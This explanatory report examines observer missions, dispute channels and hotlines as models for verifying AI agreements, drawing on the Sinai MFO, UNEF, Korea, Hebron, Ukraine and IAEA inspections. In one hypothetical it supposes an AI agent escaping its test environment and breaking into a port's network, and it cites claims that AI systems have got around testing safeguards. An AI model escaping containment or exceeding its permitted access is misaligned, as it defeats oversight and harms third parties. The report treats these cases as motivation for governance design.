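# Multinational Observers, Dispute Channels and Hotlines for AI Agreements

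## Observers, hotlines and the commitments they would check

The parties to an agreement use observer missions to check on one another, dispute channels to settle what the agreement means, and hotlines to reach each other in an emergency. States built most of these standing arrangements for armies and nuclear weapons. Governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have begun to make promises about AI that their rivals would like to check, and the older arrangements are an obvious place to look for a template.

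An observer mission is a standing body that watches, checks and reports on an agreement but cannot enforce it. The mission in Sinai, between Egypt and Israel, is an example. It produces evidence, such as counts, photographs and signed reports on whether a unit was where the treaty allows it to be.

Dispute channels produce agreed interpretations. In arms control, the usual channel is a consultative commission, a private forum where treaty parties raise and settle questions about compliance. An AI version might have to decide whether ten medium-sized training runs that feed into one model count as one large run, a question that more inspection cannot answer.

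A hotline is a dedicated link for urgent messages between governments or their armed forces. An incident channel is a narrower, agreed route for notifying another party of a serious AI incident and answering its questions. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). An official who receives a message through either channel cannot tell from the message alone whether it is true.

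### Checking a promise and calming a crisis

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a commitment. Preventing escalation is the separate task of stopping an accident, accusation or misreading from growing into something worse.

Signatories of a September 2026 statement, covered in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, claim that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and into real-world systems. Suppose an AI agent under test at an American company gets out of its test environment and breaks into the network of a Chinese port. Washington uses the incident channel to tell Beijing that the intrusion is an accident, and passes on the technical details needed to block it. Beijing cannot confirm that it was an accident, but it may still hold back from retaliating because an attacker would be unlikely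 to share the means of stopping the attack. The call would then have served its purpose without verifying Washington's account.

Observers at the same company might meanwhile have confirmed that every training run that year stayed under an agreed limit. That finding could be correct and still be useless to the official in Beijing who has to decide that night what to do about the port. Verification can even make a crisis more likely, because confirming a violation also means accusing someone of breaking the agreement.

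### Who promises what to whom

How hard it is to check a commitment depends a good deal on who is checking whom. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, and a multilateral treaty with its own verification body, on the grounds that a domestic regulator needs quite different things from the hardware than a treaty body does.

States can't compel each other to admit inspectors, so inspectors enter only with the host's consent. A government can pass a law requiring inspections of companies on its own soil, though it may choose not to. The White House accord of 2026, for example, is voluntary. Under it, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

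Companies are also rivals. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta supported continuing, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian news report. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to the others, and it has no right to inspect a competitor's data centre to check whether the competitor has slowed too. Any check between companies therefore probably needs an outsider whom both accept.

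When a state makes a commitment about AI, it is mostly promising on behalf of companies. The War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* describes a hypothetical US–China agreement in which national law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run technical secretariat receives a narrow extract of them. If the domestic record-keeping fails, the secretariat has nothing to review.

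### Commitments and the evidence for them

Four terms come up in nearly every proposal. Training is the computation that creates a model from data. Inference is the use of the finished model to do work. Compute is the processing capacity that both use, mostly specialised chips in data centres. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model.

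Researchers have studied a **limit on training** more than any other commitment, because compute is physical. The agreement imagined in War on the Rocks would require each side to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Evidence would include chip inventories, records of what the chips did, and outside signs, such as power consumption, that can be checked against those records. This evidence covers only chips that the monitors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the problem into stopping misuse of monitored chips, stopping new chips from leaking away, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures they use, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company.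 Some of the rest belong to smaller known firms, but at least hundreds of thousands have no known owner.

To check a commitment to a **pre-release test**, a rival or regulator needs the test result and evidence that the company deployed the same model it tested, which is harder to get. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this among the claims that verification tools might prove, along with the claim that a given set of chips is doing inference and no training. Amodo builds such tools and may be too optimistic about them, but the list is useful because each claim is narrow enough to be true or false. Evidence about the test itself might come from an embedded evaluator, an outside expert with continuing access inside the company.

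Inspectors can check only part of a **security measure**, such as a promise to guard a model's weights against theft. They can look at the locks, and hired attackers can try to get past them, but inspectors can barely check whether someone has already taken a copy. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data.

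A **duty to report incidents** is awkward to check. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants more transparency about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes a voluntary French-led declaration in which governments and companies together promise early warning of serious cyber and AI control incidents. A report is evidence of compliance, but a lack of reports could mean either that nothing happened or that incidents were hidden. To find out which, someone has to compare the reports with sources the reporting party does not control, such as victims, whistleblowers and system logs held by others.

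Some commitments have no agreed evidence of compliance. Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen in late 2026 that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a partial solution for weapons, in which inspectors would examine only the subsystems that control the use of force and check that no AI can command them. Inspectors could then assess a drone's design, but not how much attention its human operator pays.

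### Why restraint has to be visible

Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). Harack and colleagues argue more generally that in many cases a state will not bind itself unless it can see that its counterpart is similarly bound. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways to check limits on research, also starts from the premise that countries need justified confidence in each other's compliance and cannot get it from promises alone.

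According to Harack and colleagues, verification detects violations, deters them, and lets a compliant party prove that it is complying. The third purpose, which people tend to forget, is why a government that intends to comply might want inspectors on its own territory.

How much visibility is enough? The prisoner's dilemma, played repeatedly, gives a rough answer. Each round, a party earns R if both sides keep the deal and T, which is larger, if it cheats while the other side complies. If the deal has collapsed each side earns P, which is smaller than R. Let δ be the probability that another round follows, q the chance per round that monitoring catches a cheat, and f the chance per round that monitoring raises a false accusation while both sides comply. Assume, harshly, that any accusation ends the deal for good. Complying then pays at least as well as cheating only if

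(R − P)(1 − δ + δq) ≥ (T − P)(1 − δ + δf)

With invented values of R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, and no false alarms, monitors need to catch a cheat only about 11% of the time in each round. The required rate is so low because a cheater has to avoid detection round after round. Each percentage point of false alarms raises it by two points, so a 10% false-alarm rate pushes it to 31%. If the false-alarm rate is above roughly 44%, no detection rate is high enough.

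The payoff from cheating, T, matters even more. If T rises above 21 in this example, even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating, because the cheater collects one round's winnings before anyone reacts. War on the Rocks raises a real-world counterpart. If a large enough lead in AI turns out to be durable and decisive, the leading country has no incentive to join a monitoring scheme, however good the instruments are. Harack and colleagues point out that recognising a violation sooner works like a higher δ, and at δ = 0.99 the ceiling on T rises from 21 to 201. Nobody knows how large T is for frontier AI.

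### False alarms and missed violations

Monitoring can wrongly accuse a party that complied or clear a party that cheated. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. With the instruments available, a government could make fewer false accusations only by treating more doubtful tremors as earthquakes, which made it more likely to miss a real test.

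On-site inspection could reduce both, but it meant letting in people who might also be spies. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they had other differences too. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

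False alarms and missed violations do different kinds of harm to different parties. A false alarm first harms the innocent party, which must either open sensitive sites to clear its name or refuse and look guilty. It then harms the agreement, because opponents at home can point to the dispute as proof that the agreement is a fraud. A missed violation harms the party that kept its word, which has fallen behind without knowing it.

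The harm a missed violation could do varies greatly with the subject, and states demand stricter verification where the harm would be greater. Harack and colleagues contrast two treaties. States would not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the verification problem, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought a hidden violation was unlikely to threaten them seriously. If governments come to see AI as decisive for military power, they will probably want verification closer to the chemical standard, or stricter, and accept more false alarms to get it.

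The three arrangements start to depend on one another here. In the calculation above, any accusation ends the agreement. That is no longer true with a working dispute channel, because the parties can discuss an odd reading privately before anyone announces a breach. The agreement can then survive monitors who are sometimes wrong. A hotline can give the parties the days they need for these discussions.

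### Where things stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, public reporting shows no AI treaty with an inspectorate (a permanent institution whose own staff inspect on behalf of all parties).

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights is a binding treaty that opened for signature in 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union all signed it. Critics cited in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* say it lacks enforcement mechanisms. The treaty also exempts national security activities and lets each state decide how far its duties apply to private companies, so it leaves out most of what a rival would want to inspect.

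The rest are proposals. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification, but their statement creates no such body, and Hindustan Times lists the United States, China, Britain and France among the absent. On 21 November, UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended with an agreement to talk for two more years but no commitment to binding rules. The forum decides by consensus, so any one country can block a text, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains. Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to begin discussions on a risk framework with independent oversight, which he wants within a year, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). On 25 November, a UN committee approved a much milder draft resolution on the UN's role in discussions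 of non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions, with objections from both the United States and the European Union.

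## How the observer mission in Sinai works

The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) has watched both sides of the border between Egypt and Israel since 25 April 1982, the day Israel returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt. It fairly closely matches what people propose for AI, but its job is easier than an AI observer's would be because it mostly counts soldiers, tanks and guns.

### Limits in four zones

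Annex I of the *Egypt-Israel peace treaty* (1979) limits military forces in four zones, which run from the Suez Canal in the west to a strip inside Israel in the east.

| Zone | Where | What the treaty allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Egypt, east of the Suez Canal | One mechanised infantry division: up to 22,000 personnel, 230 tanks, 480 armoured personnel vehicles, 126 artillery pieces and 126 anti-aircraft guns |
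| B | Egypt, central Sinai | Four border battalions: up to 4,000 personnel with light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C | Egypt, along the border and the Gulf of Aqaba | Egyptian civil police with light weapons, and the observer force |
| D | Israel, along the border | Four infantry battalions: up to 4,000 personnel and 180 armoured personnel vehicles, with no tanks or artillery |

The annex forbids all forces, weapons and fortifications in the zones except those it specifically permits, so an observer who finds a tank in Zone B can call it a breach without asking what the tank is for. Within the zones, Egyptian combat aircraft may fly only over Zone A and Israeli ones only over Zone D, and both countries may build only civilian airfields there.

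A limit on training compute could in theory work the same way, but a ban on "dangerous" AI research could not, because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work.

### From a visit to a correction

Infantry battalions staff the checkpoints and observation posts in Zone C. The much smaller Civilian Observer Unit, which had fifteen members when the MFO published its 1999 handbook, carries out the regular checks across all four zones. Annex I requires a check at least twice a month. After a preparatory reconnaissance flight, the observers spend two to four days travelling by vehicle and helicopter, always with a liaison officer from the host country's army. Over a complete cycle, they visit every Egyptian and Israeli installation in the zones.

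According to Vannoni's *Sensors in the Sinai* (1998), the unit's American predecessors counted people and weapons by hand around 1980. Each team had two American civilians and an officer from the host country. The count took two days in Zone A and one day each in Zones B and C.

Either party can also demand an extra check, which the observers must carry out within 48 hours. This is a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection that one party demands because it suspects a violation. However, the party that demands it sends none of its own staff and learns only what the observers report.

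The Force Commander, who runs operations in Sinai, takes any possible breach to the Director General, who decides whether it is a violation, according to MFO's *Preparation*. Under the Protocol that Egypt and Israel signed in August 1981 to create the MFO, the Commander must report to both governments at the same time, within 24 hours of a check or a confirmed violation. The Protocol also gives the party at fault 48 hours from confirmation to correct the violation, and requires it to tell the MFO when it has done so.

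If Israel asks on a Monday morning for a check on an Egyptian camp in Zone B, the observers have until Wednesday morning to do it. If they find a tank there and the Director General confirms the violation on Thursday morning, both governments should have the report by Friday morning, and the tank should be gone by Saturday morning. The Protocol sets no deadline for the Director General's decision, so a doubtful case can take longer. According to the handbook, most corrections came at once and others followed a period of talks. A party that refuses to correct a violation faces no penalty. Under the treaty, the dispute goes to negotiation and, if that fails, to conciliation or arbitration.

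The Protocol gives the observers the freedom of movement their tasks require, but it sets conditions on their flights. Verification flights need clearance from the host's authorities, under procedures meant to ensure they can proceed on time. Reconnaissance flights in Zone C require only notice. MFO aircraft need clearance from both countries to cross the border. A host that wanted to slow the observers down without openly breaking the agreement would probably start by delaying their flights.

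### Private reports and changes to the rules

The observer mission in Sinai has a dispute channel and a sort of local hotline attached to it. Annex I requires an Egyptian liaison office in El-Arish and an Israeli one in Beer-Sheba, with a direct telephone line between them and lines from both to the observers' command. The offices are meant to settle problems in carrying out the annex and keep errors and misreadings from escalating. Liaison officers meet at least monthly, or within 24 hours if either party or the Force Commander asks. They decide by agreement between Egypt and Israel and refer whatever they can't settle to senior commanders. Officers from the Commander's staff also see their Egyptian and Israeli counterparts every day, according to the MFO.

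The MFO reports violations directly to the two governments, never to the public or a third party. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) credits this practice with keeping small breaches from becoming public quarrels about prestige. It is much harder for a general to quietly move a few vehicles back across a line after a newspaper has called them a treaty violation. MFO members are also bound to secrecy even after they leave.

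The governments have used the same channel to change what the treaty permits. Either can ask for a review, which must begin within three months, but any amendment needs the consent of both. The original text allowed no Egyptian soldiers in Zone C. On 1 September 2005 the MFO began monitoring Egyptian border guards there, along the frontier with Gaza, under terms the two countries had agreed. They amended those terms in 2007, 2018 and 2021. The MFO checks the number, type and location of the guards and their weapons, equipment and infrastructure. It also verifies other activities that the two countries agree on. During the 2010s these included Egyptian army deployments, well above the treaty limits, against Islamist insurgents in northern Sinai.

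This flexibility has probably saved the treaty from becoming obsolete. But people outside the two governments can read the 1979 limits and not all the later permissions, so an analyst who spots Egyptian tanks in Zone C on a satellite photograph can't tell from the treaty whether they are a breach. An AI agreement would also need frequent revision, since a compute threshold can go out of date within a year or two. If the parties revised it privately, outsiders would similarly be unable to judge compliance.

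### A body outside the United Nations

Egypt and Israel originally wanted UN observers but suspected that the Security Council might refuse. So on the day they signed the treaty, President Carter promised both leaders in writing that the United States would arrange an alternative force if the UN did not provide one. The mandate of the existing UN force in Sinai lapsed in July 1979. Vannoni attributes this to a Soviet veto, but according to MFO's *Origins*, the Council never formally considered a new mandate. On 18 May 1981 the Council's president announced that the UN could not supply the force, and Egypt and Israel negotiated the Protocol with American help.

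The mission answers to the two countries it watches. They jointly appoint its Director General for a renewable four-year term and may replace that person early. The Director General picks the Force Commander, who must be of a different nationality from the Director General. Both countries must approve that choice and the budget.

Under the Protocol, Egypt and Israel split the costs that nobody else covers. In practice, other countries make smaller contributions, and Egypt, Israel and the United States each pay a third of the rest, with the US share subject to approval by Congress. Nine other governments contributed in the 2025 fiscal year, including Japan, Germany and Norway, according to the MFO. The MFO's annual budget was $73.7 million in 1988 and $51 million by 1995, where it stayed for the rest of the decade.

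The MFO considers that its neutrality has "never been in doubt", and the two parties do have equal formal powers over it and receive the same reports at the same time. But its staff has come disproportionately from the United States. Four of the first five Directors General came from the American diplomatic service. In 1999 all fifteen civilian observers were US nationals, about half of them on loan from the State Department. The treaty as signed barred observers from the five permanent members of the Security Council, which include the United States, but the Protocol requires only that the two parties agree on which nations take part.

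The United States is a close ally of Israel and a major donor to both Israel and Egypt, so the MFO is not neutral in the sense of having no connection to the dispute. Egypt and Israel accepted Americans anyway. A 1977 report by the US General Accounting Office, which Vannoni quotes, found that Israel lacked confidence in some members of the UN force, and that both sides trusted only the United States to run the early-warning system of that period. Israelis also remembered that Egypt had ordered an earlier UN force out in 1967, shortly before war broke out. Egypt and Israel seem to have cared more about having a country they both trusted and would be sorry to offend than about having one with no stake. It is hard to name a country that both Washington and Beijing trust and would be sorry to offend.

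### Sensors in the mountain passes

The Sinai Field Mission, an American civilian operation, ran that early-warning system and supplied the MFO's first observers. In a 1975 agreement, Israel gave up the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for heavy forces across the peninsula, on condition that Americans would watch them. The mission began on 22 February 1976 with between 200 and 300 ground sensors in four fields.

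The sensors went off about 200 times a day, almost always for innocent reasons. Roughly 6,000 authorized vehicles entered the sensor fields each month. Camels and gazelles produced much the same signal as a person on foot, and rodents chewed through the connectors because they liked the salt left by technicians' hands.

Operators had buried the seismic sensors in rows of three at right angles to the road. A heavy vehicle triggered even the sensors farthest from the road, so operators could roughly judge a vehicle's weight by which sensors it set off. They could also tell its speed and direction from the recordings. They then looked for the vehicle through a telescope or a night-vision device. If it was unauthorized, an American diplomat at the base camp reported it to both governments and the UN, who could receive the message within five minutes.

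Over nearly four years the mission reported 90 violations. At 200 alarms a day, at most about one alarm in 3,000 led to a reported violation. The share was probably lower, since 19 of the violations involved unidentified aircraft and so may not have begun with a sensor alarm. The sensors would have done more harm than good if the mission had passed on every alarm as an accusation. The system was tolerable because people had the authority to investigate alarms and dismiss them. Monitors of AI data centres would presumably also face many false alarms, caused by power readings or chip logs rather than camels.

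Of the 90 violations, Vannoni counts 67 by Israel and only two by Egypt. The location of the sensors largely determined whose violations the mission would find, so these counts don't show that Israel cheated more. The sensor fields lay at the extreme eastern edge of the buffer zone, beside a thin strip of Israeli-held territory and well away from the Egyptian lines, and in the early days nobody had clearly marked the boundaries.

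The mission also calmed a few scares. When Israeli soldiers practised with small arms, and when Egyptian builders used explosives, the other side feared that fighting had resumed, and the Americans quickly explained the noise. Neither side had broken any rule, so the Americans' role in these cases was to prevent escalation.

Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who commanded the UN force, thought that the mission added very little security, covered a tiny part of the desert and used old-fashioned equipment. Vannoni, who worked at an American laboratory with a centre for this kind of monitoring, replies that control of a small pass can decide a war, and that simple, unclassified sensors were easier for both armies to trust. The General Accounting Office was closer to Siilasvuo on the technology. It judged the surveillance and reporting less important than the American presence itself, and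 concluded that machines could have replaced some of the staff from the start if the US government had not wanted Americans to be seen there.

### The record since 1982

The Civilian Observer Unit carried out its 1,000th verification mission between 11 and 15 February 2024, according to MFO's *News & Media*. The required minimum of two missions a month would come to about 1,003 since April 1982. So the observers seem to have kept very close to that minimum for four decades, including during the insurgency and the first months of the war in Gaza. Egypt and Israel also seem to have rarely demanded extra checks, unless the MFO counts those separately.

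The available record describes the observers' activity. The MFO does not publish their findings, so outsiders cannot work out how often they caught a violation or raised a false alarm. The deterrence calculation in the previous section depends on both rates. The 1999 handbook and The Foreign Service Journal acknowledge violations by both sides, and the Journal adds that none had threatened the peace. That is believable, but the MFO published the handbook itself, and readers cannot check either account.

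The insurgency changed how the observers could work. The Protocol's promise of free movement binds Egypt and Israel, but it did not protect the observers from insurgents. In September 2015 roadside bombs wounded six of the MFO's soldiers in northern Sinai, and from 2016 the force moved much of its staff to the south. The handbook had listed the Commander's headquarters at el Gorah, about 20 kilometres from the Mediterranean, and thirty remote posts across Zone C. The main headquarters is now at Sharm el-Sheikh, at the peninsula's southern tip, and the force numbers about 1,200 soldiers and civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *قيادة جديدة للقوات الدولية في سيناء تعزز استمرار معاهدة السلام المصرية*, an Arabic news report on a recent change of commander. In 1983 it had 2,692 military personnel, not counting civilians.

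In September 2025 a dispute over Egyptian forces in Sinai became public. Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. to press Egypt on military build up in Sinai* (2025) reports that Israel asked the Trump administration to step in after direct talks with Egypt made no progress. Israeli officials said Egypt had given no reasonable explanation when Israel raised the matter through diplomatic and military channels. One official added that the observers had dramatically cut their flights over Sinai, which made it harder to see what was going on. An Egyptian official denied the claims and said Washington had not raised the issue recently. Al Manassa's *Cairo defends Sinai deployments, slams Netanyahu’s pressure campaign* (2025) reports that Egypt's State Information Service then issued a statement defending the deployments and later softened it.

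The Israeli claims came from unnamed officials during a bitter quarrel over Gaza, and they may be exaggerated. If they are accurate, the observers could see less just when one party most wanted them to watch. Even if the claims are false, Egypt had no published finding it could use to clear itself. Secrecy had contained small disputes for decades, but it helped little once one side went to the press. The liaison officers did not settle the complaint, and Israel took it to the United States, the only outsider with real influence over both countries.

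### Observers, aid and interests

Egypt and Israel fought four wars between 1948 and 1973 and have fought none since the treaty. The observers are only part of the reason. Egypt got Sinai back, which removed its main reason to attack, and Israel no longer had to prepare for war with its strongest neighbour. For decades the United States has also given Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid, and Israel considerably more. A government that broke the treaty would risk losing that aid as well as starting a war.

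Egypt and Israel still have an interest in keeping the peace. In 2026 Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, said the peace accords continue to serve his country's national interest, though he thought Israel was keeping its commitments only "to some extent", according to JNS's *Egypt FM*. Israel had recently approved a $34.9 billion deal to supply Egypt with gas until 2040. Even the MFO's handbook attributes the mission's success ultimately to both countries' determination to live in peace.

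The peace between Egypt and Israel has held even though the observer force has shrunk by more than half, abandoned many of its northern positions and, according to Israeli officials, flies much less. This shows fairly convincingly that the peace does not depend on the number of observers. It doesn't show whether the peace would hold with none, because the two countries have not tried that since 1982.

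The observers' contribution is easier to see in smaller matters than in the absence of war. Israel let Egypt station border guards in Zone C in 2005, and later allowed a good deal more. It would probably have agreed more slowly without observers it trusted to count them. The daily meetings also let each army ask about an odd movement before its politicians hear of it. However, these benefits went to two governments that already wanted the treaty to last and had a rich ally paying them to keep it, and nobody is in a position to pay the United States and China to keep an AI agreement.

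## How host consent and small membership sustain or end missions

The MFO works in the Sinai desert, from which Egypt expelled a UN force in May 1967. That force had kept the line between Egypt and Israel fairly quiet for ten years, and war broke out 18 days after Egypt asked it to leave. Both missions have depended on host consent, which is permission to work on a state's territory or a company's premises that the host can withdraw. Missions in Korea, Hebron, Ukraine, North Korea and Iran have also lost consent, though rarely as suddenly as in 1967.

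### How Egypt removed the UN force

The UN Emergency Force (UNEF) entered Egypt in November 1956 under an agreement between President Nasser and UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld. It was a buffer force of soldiers, not inspectors, and had 3,378 troops by May 1967. Its posts were only on the Egyptian side of the line.

When Egypt's ambassador told Hammarskjöld in November 1956 that the force must leave once Egyptian consent ended, Hammarskjöld replied that Egypt could not withdraw consent before the force had finished its task. They agreed that Egypt would be guided "in good faith" by the General Assembly resolution it had accepted, and that the UN would keep the force in place until its task was complete. Neither promise specified who would decide when the task was complete. Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1957) reproduces a later memo in which Hammarskjöld accepted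 that Egypt had the right to end its consent, and asked only whether the UN should and could limit that right.

The promises held for less than two days under pressure. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1967) records these events. At ten in the evening on 16 May, an Egyptian brigadier handed the force's commander a letter asking him to pull his troops back from the border. The commander replied that only the Secretary-General could order that. By the next day Egyptian soldiers had occupied one UN post, and on 18 May they forced UN sentries out of others. The sentries did not resist, because they had no mandate to use force. Egypt's formal request reached U Thant, Hammarskjöld's successor, 44 hours after the brigadier's letter, and he ordered the withdrawal that evening.

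Critics blamed U Thant for giving in so fast. He could reasonably answer that Egyptian troops had already moved up to the line, so the force no longer separated anyone. Two of the governments supplying its soldiers were also ready to bring them home as soon as Egypt asked, so the mission was about to lose its contributors' consent as well as its host's. But he may have made a mistake two days earlier when he told Egypt that he would treat a request for a partial or temporary pullback as a request for complete withdrawal. That left Egypt few options besides backing down or expelling the whole force.

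On the morning of 18 May, U Thant asked whether Israel would take the force on its side of the line. Israel's representative had just claimed a voice in the decision to withdraw, but he called this idea entirely unacceptable. With posts in both countries, the UN could have kept some observers in place after Egypt's refusal. (The MFO does work on both sides.)

### Six missions compared

| Mission | Who had to consent | Renewal rule | Freedom of movement | Who received reports | What ended or weakened it |
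|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEF, 1956–1967 | Egypt, the only host | No fixed term | Egyptian side of the line | UN General Assembly, every year | Egypt withdrew consent |
| Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, Korea, since 1953 | The two opposing commands | None; lasts as long as the armistice | Demilitarised zone and named ports of entry | Military Armistice Commission, then both commanders | Obstruction; inspections stopped in 1956; North Korea removed the members from its side in 1993 and 1995 |
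| Temporary International Presence in Hebron, 1997–2019 | Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) | Both had to agree, in practice every six months | Within Hebron, coordinated with both authorities | Both parties and five contributing states, in private | Israel declined to renew |
| Special Monitoring Mission, Ukraine, 2014–2022 | All 57 states of the OSCE, a European security organisation | Unanimous, in later years annual | All of Ukraine on paper, much less in the east | Member states and the public | Invasion, then Russia's refusal to renew |
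| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in North Korea, 1992–2009 | North Korea, by agreement with the agency | No expiry, but a state can leave the underlying treaty on three months' notice | Declared sites, later only frozen plants | The agency's board, which can go to the Security Council | North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and 2009 |
| IAEA in Iran, since 1974 | Iran, by agreement with the agency | As in North Korea | Declared sites; in late 2026 only the Bushehr power plant | The agency's board and the Security Council | Military attacks, then Iran's refusal of access |

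### How the Korean commission lost its purpose

The armistice of July 1953 limited the troops and weapons that either side could bring into Korea and created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. The UN side chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the northern side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission reported to the Military Armistice Commission, which passed the reports to the opposing commanders, as Jonsson describes.

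The Korean armistice text, available from the USC US-China Institute, promises inspectors complete freedom of movement to, from and within the demilitarised zone. But reinforcements arrived through ports and airfields outside the zone, where inspectors depended on whichever army was in control for access. *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a June 1956 newspaper report on Papers Past, says the Swedish member had reported "many months" without any control in North Korea as early as 1954. Sweden proposed abolishing the commission the following year. Dodis, the Swiss diplomatic archive, dates the end of all inspections to 1956.

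The UN Command complained that the other side was obstructing inspections, and it eventually sent the inspection teams away. A year later, partly because the other side could obstruct inspections, it announced that it would no longer observe the armistice's limits on new weapons. By early 1958 the United States had placed nuclear weapons in South Korea.

The commission itself carried on. In January 1993, North Korea told the Czech delegation to leave its camp as soon as possible, according to Olsa (2013), in *Images shed light on work of Czechoslovakia*. North Korea had nominated Czechoslovakia when it was a communist ally, but the Czech Republic was a democracy. North Korea removed the Polish delegation two years later. By then the commission had suspended most of its activities, though a small team stayed and occasional meetings continued, according to the Better Evidence Project. When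 the commission met for the 3,000th time in 2007, the Swedish, Swiss and Polish delegates all entered from the southern side, according to Stars and Stripes' *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting* (2007).

Nobody ever had to renew the commission, which is probably why it still exists. It has had almost nothing to inspect since 1956.

### Hebron, Ukraine and the renewal date

The first observer mission in Hebron, a divided city in the West Bank, began in May 1994 after a settler killed 29 Palestinian worshippers there. It left in August because the parties did not agree to extend it. *The Temporary International Presence in Hebron (TIPH)*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, explains that Israel had consented to the mission partly to keep the massacre from wrecking its talks with the Palestinians.

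A second mission started in February 1997 and lasted 22 years. Its unarmed observers wrote two reports a week, which went only to the two parties and the contributing countries, according to INSS (2019). Both parties had to agree to each extension, and they did so about forty times. In January 2019, when the mission had 64 observers, Prime Minister Netanyahu ended it, saying "We will not allow an international force to act against us", as quoted in JNS's *Israel decides to end mandate of international observers in Hebron*. The PLO had signed the renewal, but its signature alone could not extend the mission. A joint statement by the contributing states, published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, offered to continue if both parties asked.

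Keeping its reports private did not protect the mission permanently. Six weeks before Netanyahu's announcement, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz described a leaked internal report that accused Israel of regularly breaking international law in Hebron. Israel also had complaints about the conduct of individual observers, so the leak may not have been decisive.

The OSCE sent monitors to Ukraine in March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, with the agreement of all 57 member states. They published reports nearly every day, in three languages, recording ceasefire violations and each time someone turned a patrol away or jammed a drone. Most of these refusals happened in areas held by Russian-backed forces, whose consent the mission needed in practice even though they were not a party to its mandate.

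Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and most of the monitors left within two weeks. The mission's annual mandate lapsed on 31 March because Russia refused to renew it, although Ukraine, the host, had wanted the mission to stay. Host consent is necessary but not always sufficient, because members of the sponsoring organisation may also hold a veto.

### Nuclear inspectors in North Korea and Iran

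Nuclear inspection has a firmer legal basis. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign safeguards agreements, which have no renewal date and give IAEA inspectors standing rights to check those states' nuclear material.

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency came into force in April 1992. Inspectors soon found that their samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made, and in February 1993 the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused. In March it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended that notice one day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, inspectors kept a constant watch on its frozen reactor until December 2002, when North Korea ordered them out. It left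 the treaty in January 2003. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and they have not been back since.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. The IAEA stopped its checks and withdrew its staff for their own safety. Iran agreed to this first withdrawal but did not order it. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, though it has not left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The IAEA maintains in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances.

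In Cairo in September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, and by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged ones, according to IAEA (2025). The next day the agency's board passed a resolution pressing Iran for information on its uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. New American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped inspections again.

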